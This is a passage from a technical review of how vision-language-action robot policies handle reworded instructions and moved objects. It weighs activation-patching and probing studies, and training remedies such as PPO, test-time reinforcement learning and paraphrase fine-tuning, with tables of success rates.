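A policy should react weakly to a synonym, but a weak reaction to the name of an absent object suggests that the noun hardly matters. This is consistent with the use of the Long suite, on which π0.5 kept more than half of its success under the wrong-instruction probe. The strong reaction to reversed directions is ambiguous, because a policy that understood the new direction would also depart from the demonstration. The study therefore shows that the words influence the movement, but not whether the policy interprets them correctly.

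The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are also shaky. Exact patching needs an extra run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a cheaper approximation:

effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · ∇M

Here a is the vector of activations at a layer, and ∇M, computed in the altered run, is the rate at which the error M changes with each activation. At selected layers, the gradient-based estimates had a correlation with exact patching of 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, exact patching also gave a large effect, but with the opposite sign.

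No robot carried out these predicted movements, so the study can't show whether an error would have grown until the task failed or the policy would have corrected it at the next step.

### Reaching the right bowl and still failing

A policy can fail on a reworded instruction by going to the wrong object, or by going to the right one and not finishing the task. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, ran full episodes and scored these separately. They used GR00T N1.7 and two Spatial tasks in the same scene, which ask for the bowl on the stove and the bowl on the wooden cabinet. They changed only the landmark word, using synonyms such as "hotplate" and "sideboard" that the training instructions did not contain. An episode counted as choosing a bowl if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of it. The results, in per cent, were:

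| Landmark in the instruction | Stove: right bowl | Stove: completed | Cabinet: right bowl | Cabinet: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Five synonyms | 95 | 90 | 89 | 68 |
| Three made-up words | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The tests with made-up words show that the policy doesn't simply go to the usual bowl whatever the landmark. When the instruction used a synonym for the other landmark, the policy went to the other bowl in 41 of 50 episodes on one task and all 50 on the other, so the meaning of an unfamiliar word did affect which bowl it chose. But 81 cabinet episodes with synonyms still failed. The policy came near the right bowl in 54 of them, near neither bowl in 27, and near the wrong bowl in none.

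This complicates Kim and colleagues' view that most failures on LIBERO-Para come from picking the wrong task. They based this on how far the gripper strayed from successful paths, but a robot that reached the right bowl and then did something odd might stray just as far. The evidence for this kind of failure is still narrow, since most of it comes from furniture words in a single task. On the stove task, only "hotplate" clearly lowered completion, to 31 of 50 episodes.

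Kurihara and Sunamoto then patched the landmark word's vectors before and after the connector, a small module between GR00T's vision-language model and the network that generates its actions. Before the connector, replacing the vectors for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet", or the reverse, sent the arm to the other bowl in all 50 episodes of each task. After the connector, the same replacement did so in none of the 50 episodes of one task and 1 of 50 in the other. At that point the choice of bowl no longer depended on the landmark vectors alone, since replacing any two of three groups of vectors (the landmark, the rest of the instruction and the image) changed the bowl in 41 to 50 of 50 episodes.

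Patching also helped with the five synonyms that had the lowest completion rates. Completion rose from 158 to 244 of 250 episodes when the original word's vectors were copied in before the connector, and to 217 when they were copied in after it.

Hiding an instruction's words at the wrong point in the network can make them seem unnecessary. The robot never completed the stove task when the landmark phrase was removed from the instruction itself. But when all the instruction's words were hidden from the action generator after the connector, it still completed the task in 45 of 50 episodes, presumably because the connector had already passed the information on to the image vectors.

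### What survives a paraphrase

Yin and Zhang found a similar pattern on LIBERO's Goal suite. They compared the movement a policy predicted for a paraphrased instruction with the movements it predicted for all ten original instructions from the same image. The closest match was the correct task for 94% of paraphrases with π0.5, 68% with VLA-Adapter and 52% with SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance. Their π0.5 completed 74% of the paraphrased tasks, so it probably failed some of them after starting in the right direction.

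Yin and Zhang then patched VLA-Adapter just before the last block of its action network, replacing the paraphrase's language features with those of the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. This shows that the harmful difference was present in those features and that the rest of the network could do the task. Yin and Zhang take the result as proof that the correct task had survived the paraphrase, but features copied from the original instruction would have supplied the correct task even if the paraphrase had erased it.

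A further experiment provides better evidence that the features still contain information about the task after paraphrasing. The researchers used eight of the tasks to estimate 32 directions in which paraphrasing shifts the features, then removed those directions from the features of the other two tasks. Although this added no information about the correct task, the gap between the movements for original and paraphrased instructions fell by almost half. Removing 32 random directions left the gap unchanged. Success rose from 55% to 90%, though in only 20 episodes.

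### A named object that the arm ignores

The same gap appears when the instruction asks for a different object in a familiar scene. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies on the Object suite, always asking for an object that was visible and within reach. Depending on the policy, the arm went for the scene's original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of episodes and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the original target 81% of the time and GR00T N1.7 did so 94% of the time.

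Linear probes on those two models nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activations for the instruction. The policies had not lost the new name, but this does not show that they connected it to anything in the image. The activations come from the words of the instruction, so a probe can succeed just by telling "butter" from "soup". *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) similarly reports over 99% accuracy in identifying the type of prompt in models whose behaviour often hardly depended on it.

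Jiang and colleagues' results for π0.5 differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, in whose tests π0.5 usually went to where the requested object had been in training. The two teams used different combinations of scenes and requests, and perhaps different trained versions of the model, so it is unclear which behaviour is more typical.

### How networks represent and use position

Object position has received less attention than wording, but several studies from autumn 2026 address it. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, an open robot policy trained in simulation. A linear probe on its vision-language model explained 75% of the variation in the target's position in houses not used to fit the probe. The typical error along each axis was less than the gripper's width. The network also represented distance to the target in two nearly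 independent ways, a coarse one for the approach and a fine one for the last 15 centimetres.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) tests whether such information affects the movement, using MolmoBot, π0.5 and a third policy, MolmoAct2. The difficulty is separating the target object's identity from its location. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction names the apple. The researchers copy in activations from a run in which the fruits are swapped and the instruction names the banana, so the target is on the left in both runs. If the copied activations carry the target's identity, the arm should go right, to the banana. If they carry its location, the arm should still go left.

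In the early layers, the vector for the noun carried the object's identity. In later layers, other text vectors carried its location, and in π0.5 so did the vectors for image patches. When the instruction stayed the same and only the fruits' positions were swapped, copying these later-layer text vectors from one scene to the other redirected the arm, so the vectors must have taken the location from the image. The action expert received the location mainly through one to three neighbouring layers. A version of MolmoBot trained with only three of its 36 connections between the two networks succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9% for the full model.

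The patching experiments covered 13 pairs of objects, two locations and only the first moment of each episode. They show that these policies can take a location from the image, but they don't show how far an object can move before the policies can no longer do so.

Grant and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They recorded activations from late layers of π0.5's action expert during one task, then copied them in, step by step, while the policy faced another scene and instruction. Excluding near ties, its movements resembled those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In a test on a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording, and the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why it fails when objects move.

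I think the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Late activations in the action expert may already contain an almost finished movement, so copying them would be much like replaying a recording. Without the copied activations, the same policy went to the displaced object.

### Two paths from the instruction to the arm

Zhang and colleagues give the most direct account of how models lose track of a moved object. They measured how much attention the vector for an object's name paid to each image patch. When they moved a wine bottle, the name's attention followed it in π0.5 but not in π0 or π0-FAST. This difference existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

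The instruction can reach π0.5's action expert by two paths. The image vectors can read the instruction and pass on what they find, or the action expert can read the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each path in turn in 200 episodes with swapped objects from the Object suite:

| Blocked path | Episodes in which π0.5 reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
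| Direct | 64 |

The count of 29 is lower than the 42 reported earlier because it excludes cases where the moved object was in another task's usual place. π0.5 evidently used the image to find the object, while the direct path pulled the arm towards the old position. Blocking either path in π0 produced no successful reaches, which fits the finding that its attention doesn't follow the object.

In the original layouts, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct path blocked. Anyone who tested only those layouts would have concluded that this path hardly matters.

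Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the useful path and suppressed the other without retraining the policy. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them in a predicted direction v. They replaced v with:

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the change in v caused by passing information from the object names to the image vectors, and v_d is the change caused by the direct path. On the Object suite with swapped positions, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, so the policy could have made the required movement in many of the original failures. On standard LIBERO, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The factor of 5 was chosen partly on episodes that were also in the evaluation, but these were a small share of the total.

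The correction improved reaching for the soup and the butter but not for the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right bottle. The same policy can therefore locate one moved object but still go to its old place, and miss another because it never connected the name to the object.

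## Experiments that change the training

Zhang and colleagues improved π0.5 without retraining it, by altering its movements as it generated them. Other researchers have changed the training. The clearest way to learn what a training method improves is to train two versions of a policy that differ only in that method and test both on the same new placements and new phrasings. Some of the experiments below do this. Others test only new placements or only new phrasings, or compare policies that differ in several ways at once.

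### Demonstrations against reward

Liu, Gao and colleagues trained OpenVLA on a simulated pick-and-place task using two methods, then tested both versions on unseen object placements and unseen instructions. In each training episode, the simulator chose one of 16 objects and one of 16 tabletops, then placed the object and a yellow plate at random inside a rectangle on the table. The instruction always had the form "put [object] on [plate]".

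One version learned by copying 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. The researchers tried up to 64,000, but scores stopped improving at about 16,000, so more demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have helped.

The other version learned by PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, which predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. An action's advantage, Â, measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of:

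min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

Here ρ is the action's probability under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and an action went better than predicted, raising its probability increases the objective only until the probability has risen by 20%, so one lucky attempt can't change the policy drastically. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and DPO, did worse than PPO on this task, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

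The table shows success rates in per cent and the points lost relative to the familiar setting:

| Test | Demonstrations | PPO | Loss, demonstrations | Loss, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 78.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Unseen phrasing | 67.2 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Unseen positions | 56.8 | 80.7 | 21.3 | 13.1 |
| Unseen starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 44.2 | 14.1 |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6 | 74.5 | 49.5 | 19.3 |

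PPO reduced the phrasing loss by 6 points and the position loss by 8, but either reduction could be chance. All the scores are multiples of 1/192, so each test probably had 192 episodes. With that many episodes, the difference between two losses has a standard error of 5 to 6 points.

The PPO version succeeded more often, by 22 points with new phrasings and 24 with new positions. But it was already 16 points ahead in the familiar setting, so most of its lead on either test came from being better at the task in general. The benefit was much larger in the last two rows, where PPO reduced the drop in success by 30 points when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose or the object moved to a new place during the episode.

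The unseen positions lay in a frame around the training rectangle, so this test required extrapolation. Both versions still grasped the object in most episodes, though the share fell from 92.2% to 86.5% for the version trained on demonstrations and from 97.4% to 94.3% for the PPO version. Most of the additional failures therefore came after the grasp, when the arm had to carry the object to a plate that had also moved.

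### One object on the table

The phrasing test used 16 new sentence patterns, such as "Take the [object] and put it on the [plate]", all of which kept the names of the object and the plate. The table held only one object and one plate, so the instruction was nearly redundant. The grab-anything agent from the toy example would have passed if it always put the object on the plate.

The version trained on demonstrations nevertheless did 11 points worse with the new wording. It still grasped the object in 88.5% of the reworded episodes, compared with 92.2% normally, so most of the extra failures again came after the grasp. It could hardly have picked the wrong object, so the unfamiliar sentence seems to have made its movements worse. A policy that recovers well from bad movements would lose less in such a test, even if it understood the sentence no better.

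Tests with two objects on the table say more about language, because the policy needs the name to choose between them. These tests used the familiar sentence pattern (all figures in per cent):

| Objects on the table | Right object grasped, demonstrations | Right object grasped, PPO | Task completed, demonstrations | Task completed, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known | 92.2 | 97.4 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
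| Two known | 79.7 | 82.3 | 61.5 | 75.0 |
| One new | 81.8 | 87.5 | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Two new | 65.6 | 75.0 | 29.7 | 57.8 |

With two known objects, the PPO version and the version trained on demonstrations grasped the right one about equally often, and the PPO version's 13-point lead in completed tasks arose mostly after the grasp. Adding the second object lowered the PPO version's score by 19 points and the other version's by 17. These results give no evidence that learning from reward made the policy better at using a familiar name. With two new objects, the PPO version grasped the right one 9 points more often, about twice the standard error, so learning from reward may have helped a little in that case. The experiment didn't combine new phrasings with a second object, which would have been a much harder test of language.

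### Wider coverage of states

Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute PPO's advantage to the situations the arm encountered during training. They plotted the gripper's paths and found that the PPO version covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles, while the other version stayed close to the motion planner's paths.

Recordings of individual episodes support this explanation. After a failed grasp, the PPO version tried again, while the version trained on demonstrations carried on despite the error. In one episode with an unfamiliar object, the demonstration-trained version kept trying to grasp something it was already holding. Such situations probably never occurred in the planner's demonstrations.

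The explanation also fits the pattern of scores. Both versions trained with objects placed in the same rectangle, so they had the same variety of layouts, but they differed in the variety of arm positions and mistakes. PPO helped most when the test put the arm in an unusual situation, and less when only the objects' starting positions changed.

Nobody varied the coverage separately in this experiment. A direct test would add demonstrations of recovery from mistakes and measure how much of the gap they close. A similar addition didn't help on the hardest level in the Doom experiments, though those demonstrations also lacked any searching. Wider coverage would not directly explain a smaller drop in performance on new phrasings, because PPO training used the same single sentence pattern. It could help only indirectly, by making the policy better at recovering from bad movements.

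### RIPT-VLA and the question of training layouts

RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, shows no such benefit on LIBERO-Plus. It scores about a point below OpenVLA-OFT both with changed layouts and with changed instructions. The full comparison in *StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company StellarEdge AI, also covers new starting poses of the arm, where RIPT-VLA scores 36.7% and OpenVLA-OFT 37.2%. PPO's lead on the corresponding test was 46 points.

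The variety of the training layouts could explain the difference. *StellaVLA* lists RIPT-VLA among the policies trained on standard LIBERO, where each object starts within a region a few centimetres wide. If RIPT-VLA's practice episodes also started from those layouts, they would have added few situations that the demonstrations hadn't covered. The PPO policy practised with objects placed across a rectangle, on many different tables.

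However, other explanations are possible. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeds in 97.1% of standard episodes, so reinforcement learning has few failures to correct, whereas the OpenVLA model that PPO improved started out performing poorly. The two projects also differ in their policies and tasks, and perhaps in training time. Settling the question would require running the same reinforcement learning with both narrow and wide starting regions.

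### Learning during the test

A policy can also go on learning after deployment. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, introduce TT-VLA, a method that updates a policy in the middle of an episode. The robot can't wait for the final success or failure, so a separate pretrained model estimates from the images and the instruction how much of the task is complete. This estimate, p, runs from 0 to 1, and the reward for each step is the change in it:

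rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

The policy updates itself every 8 steps, using PPO's clipped objective but no critic. One episode is too short to train a critic, and a perfect one would be useless here anyway. It would predict the remaining progress, 1 − pₜ₋₁, before the step and 1 − pₜ after it. Without discounting, the advantage would then be:

(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + (1 − pₜ) − (1 − pₜ₋₁) = 0

TT-VLA uses the reward itself as the advantage. For example, if the gripper drifts away from the target plate and estimated progress falls, the actions that caused this immediately become less likely.

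The researchers applied TT-VLA to four policies, using the tests of Liu, Gao and colleagues. Success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Unseen positions, before | Unseen positions, with TT-VLA | Unseen phrasing, before | Unseen phrasing, with TT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 23.8 | 25.0 | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| OpenVLA | 31.7 | 34.6 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| TraceVLA | 55.0 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| OpenVLA after PPO | 82.1 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

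TT-VLA gained between 1 and 3 points on both tests, and neither test clearly improved more than the other. Each score comes from 240 episodes, too few to distinguish any single gain from chance, but all eight gains are positive, which suggests a small real effect. However, the researchers compared four update intervals on three of the benchmark's tests and reported the best interval's scores for those tests, so some of the gain may come from this choice.

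The gains were larger when the object moved during the episode (7 points for OpenVLA and 5 for the PPO version), which is when a mid-course correction is most useful. With reworded instructions, there is an extra risk that the new wording also causes errors in the model that estimates progress.

The last row also provides a check on the original result, because a different team ran the PPO-trained policy again and got 82.1% and 86.7%, close to the original 80.7% and 89.1%.

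### Training on paraphrases

If a policy fails on new wording because it trained on only one sentence per task, one remedy is to train it on more sentences. Li and colleagues took the released OpenVLA model for LIBERO's Spatial suite and trained it for another 2,000 steps on the same demonstrations, replacing each instruction with one of 210 paraphrases. To separate the effect of the paraphrases from that of the extra training, they gave a control model the same extra training with the original instructions.

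The figures below are success rates in per cent, each from 250 episodes, except for the phrasing loss, which is in percentage points. The extra training did not include the withheld paraphrases.

| Version of OpenVLA | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Phrasing loss | Withheld paraphrase | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 85.6 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Extra training, original instructions | 82.8 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 56.4 | – |
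| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 | 83.6 | 2.8 |

Training on paraphrases removed the performance loss caused by rephrasing instructions, while the control kept most of it. A second pair of runs gave similar results, with a loss of 2.0 points after paraphrase training and 36.8 for the control. The improvement was just as large on paraphrases withheld from training, so the policy hadn't just memorised a longer list of sentences.

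The policy hadn't learned to ignore its instructions either. Its language share stayed at 97%, because it almost never completed the original task when given another task's instruction. The results were similar on the Goal suite, where a policy that ignores language can't do well. The loss fell from 36.8 to 4.0 points, while the control lost 43.6. For OpenVLA-OFT on the same suite, the loss fell from 10.4 points to zero, though the extra training, with or without paraphrases, also lowered success with the original instructions by about 3 points.

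This is a very good result for a fix that takes about an hour of training, but its scope is narrower than the table suggests. A language model wrote all the paraphrases, and the withheld ones mostly added polite phrases and filler, so they changed the instructions less than the training paraphrases did. The policy still scored about 7 points lower on sentences with typing errors, which the extra training did not include.

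The paraphrases also kept the original references to objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained this way would understand "cooktop" for "stove". Changes of that kind lowered performance the most in LIBERO-Para. An average loss near zero can also hide large effects of single words. Watts and Cui found such effects even in a π0 model trained on several phrasings of each task.

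There is little reason to expect paraphrase training to help with moved objects. The images and movements in the training data stayed the same, so the policy was not trained on new layouts.

### Training on new requests

Hou and Zhao tried to teach π0.5 to follow different requests in the same scene, such as putting the bowl on the stove instead of the plate. These are new goals, so paraphrasing the old instructions could not have supplied the right movements. They programmed a controller to produce about 150 demonstrations for each of 16 new tasks, then fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures of tasks:

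| Tasks in training | Tasks in the test | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same one | 3.75 | 90 |
| 5 new and 1 original | The 5 new | 0 | 28 |
| 5 new and 40 original | The 5 new | 0 | 4 |
| 16 new | The 16 new | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 new and 40 original | The 16 new | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The paper's abstract reports the first result as an improvement from 0% to 90%, but the baseline was 3.75%. The 90% comes from ten episodes and doesn't require language, because a policy trained on one task can simply learn that task. Success was only 28% when the policy trained on five new tasks together, and 4% when training also included LIBERO's 40 original tasks.

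Before the extra training, π0.5 scored 21.4% across the benchmark's 59 new tasks, most of which were absent from training. The two versions that also trained on the original tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4%. Success on requests with a new destination rose from 0% to only about 5%, and success on the original tasks fell by 4 to 8 points.

Hou and Zhao see this as a fundamental limit on how well such models can learn varied instructions. I don't think the evidence supports so strong a conclusion. LIBERO's Goal suite also has ten tasks in one scene, and π0.5 learns them all almost perfectly. A policy that scores 6.2% on its own training tasks has trouble learning those tasks, however well it understands the instructions. The demonstrations may be the cause, since a scripted controller produced them, whereas people produced LIBERO's. The fine-tuning method, which updates only a small set of added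 weights, may also have been unsuitable. Training a separate policy on each of the 16 tasks would be a useful check. If those policies did well, the difficulty would lie in combining the tasks.

### Remedies that help with wording only

Some designs make wording matter less by giving the policy another source of information about the task. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) built w²VLA, a policy that takes commands made up of a skill and an object instead of a free sentence. A separate vision-language model, acting as a planner, converts each request into these commands. The policy receives a map marking where the object appears in the camera image, rather than receiving the object's name directly.

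*StellaVLA* gives its policy a stored demonstration of the task as well as the instruction. The demonstration comes with a written plan and a description of the movements. The control, StarVLA-OFT, has the same base model and training data but receives no demonstration.

Both projects used LIBERO-Plus. The table adds OTTER, a policy of about the same size as w²VLA that also keeps its pretrained encoders frozen but takes the sentence as input (success rates in per cent):

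| Policy | Original | Changed instruction | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTTER | 77.2 | 20.6 | 52.3 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| StarVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 87.0 | 79.2 |
| StellaVLA | 98.8 | 95.3 | 79.3 |

Rewording the requests did not lower w²VLA's score, because the planner turned each reworded request into the same command as before, so this result tests the planner rather than the policy. Changing the layout did lower w²VLA's score, by 21.3 points, nearly as much as the 24.9 points that OTTER lost.

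Failure to find the target can't explain w²VLA's layout loss, because the policy had perfect information about where the object was. Its object maps came from the simulator, since some LIBERO objects don't look like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box). The policy also has to turn the object's position into the right movement, and it seems to have learned this only for the positions and camera angle used in training. When the camera moved, its success rate fell by 78.8 points.

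StellaVLA's demonstration improved the score on changed instructions by 8.3 points and the score on changed layouts by 0.1. According to the report, this is because a demonstration still describes the right steps when the wording changes, but its positions no longer match once the objects move. The layout score also includes episodes that only add distracting objects, so the average could hide a small effect on moved targets.

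The policy seems to identify the task mostly from the demonstration, not the instruction. When the researchers supplied a demonstration of the wrong task with the correct instruction, success on the Goal suite fell from 99.6% to zero. Because the policy relies so heavily on the demonstration, it will cope with a reworded instruction as long as it gets the right demonstration. In practice, software has to find that demonstration from the user's request, so the software must handle part of the language problem.

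The design of w²VLA has a clearer advantage on new combinations of skills and objects. In one test on a real arm, the researchers trained the model to rotate a carrot and to place a banana 5 centimetres further back, then asked it to rotate the banana and place the carrot further back. Over four such pairs of tasks, w²VLA earned 91.7% of the available points on the swapped requests, while π0.5 earned 38.2%. π0.5 usually went to the right object but performed the movement paired with that object in training.

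w²VLA succeeded partly because its training hid the detailed image features from the policy half of the time, which made it harder for the policy to guess the skill from the object's appearance. Without this step, its score on the swapped requests in one of the pairs fell from 94.4% to 58.3%. Each combination of skill and object had only six trials.

### Keeping the sentence separate from the image

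Yin and Zhang also avoided training on paraphrases, but their method keeps the sentence as the policy's input. In VLA-Adapter, a language model processes the instruction together with the current image, and they suspected that this makes the language features less stable. When they replaced the image there with a fixed dummy image but still gave the real one to the rest of the policy, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

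Their full remedy, which they call grounded semantic re-binding, sends the instruction through T5, a pretrained text encoder that never receives the image and whose weights stay frozen. The old language path gets the constant sentence "perform the task", and the part of the network that produces actions trains again from scratch. Training uses only the original ten instructions of the Goal suite. Success rates in per cent:

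| Policy | Original instructions, before | Original instructions, after | LIBERO-Para, before | LIBERO-Para, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 72.0 | 78.0 | 4.5 | 49.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 98.0 | 46.8 | 70.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 73.6 | 75.6 |

Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter while leaving the real instruction in the old path raised its LIBERO-Para score by only half a point. The policy evidently kept using the less stable features when both were available. The remedy also needed adjusting for each model. In SmolVLA, the T5 features had to enter earlier, where the network could still combine them with the image. π0.5 gained little from the T5 features, and it also kept its original instruction because its own language path already worked well.

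These results agree with those from SHIFTT and LLaRP, where frozen pretrained language models helped agents handle unfamiliar wording. Even after the remedy, VLA-Adapter still lost 27 points on LIBERO-Para. The paraphrases in LIBERO-Para often rename objects, so this loss can't be compared directly with the near-zero loss Li and colleagues achieved on milder paraphrases. The two methods could be combined, since one changes the network and the other changes the data.

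### Learning to move before learning language

A method that made policies rely more on language could make them worse at handling new layouts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues report a possible example on LIBERO-PRO. They compared π0.5 with LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, which trains a policy so that its actions depend more strongly on the instruction. The table shows average success rates in per cent over the four suites, with objects in swapped positions and with requests for a different object in the same scene:

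| Policy | Swapped positions | New request |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT, best version | 27 | 28 |

LangForce did much better than π0.5 on new requests but worse on swapped positions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that LangForce's stronger emphasis on language suppresses the visual information a policy needs to adapt to a new layout. This is plausible, but the two policies also differ in their networks and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't establish a trade-off.

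Their own method, APT, trains in two stages. The network that generates movements usually starts from random weights and learns from data with far more variety in images than in instructions, which encourages it to ignore language. APT first trains this network on images and actions alone, with the language hidden. It then adds the instructions and trains the whole policy. The idea comes from Bayes' rule:

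π(a | o, l) ∝ π(a | o) · p(l | o, a)

The first factor describes which movements make sense in the scene, and the second describes how well each movement fits the instruction. The network has to learn the second factor during the second stage, because APT doesn't compute it separately.

The scores on LIBERO-PRO don't isolate the effect of the first stage, because APT also has its own network design. A simulated pick-and-place test does, with two versions of the same design. All its episodes have random layouts:

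| What is new besides the layout | Without the first stage (%) | With the first stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 | 98 |
| The object | 56 | 84 |
| The container | 66 | 92 |
| The object and the surroundings | 34 | 58 |

The first training stage, which used no language, added 10 points when only the layout was new and 24 to 28 points when the request also named something unfamiliar. It therefore helped more with new requests than with new layouts. These results don't measure how well the agents handle paraphrases. In trials on a real arm, the researchers did change verbs and nouns in requests about known objects, but neither APT nor π0.5 lost much performance, so there was almost no loss from rephrasing for the new training to reduce.
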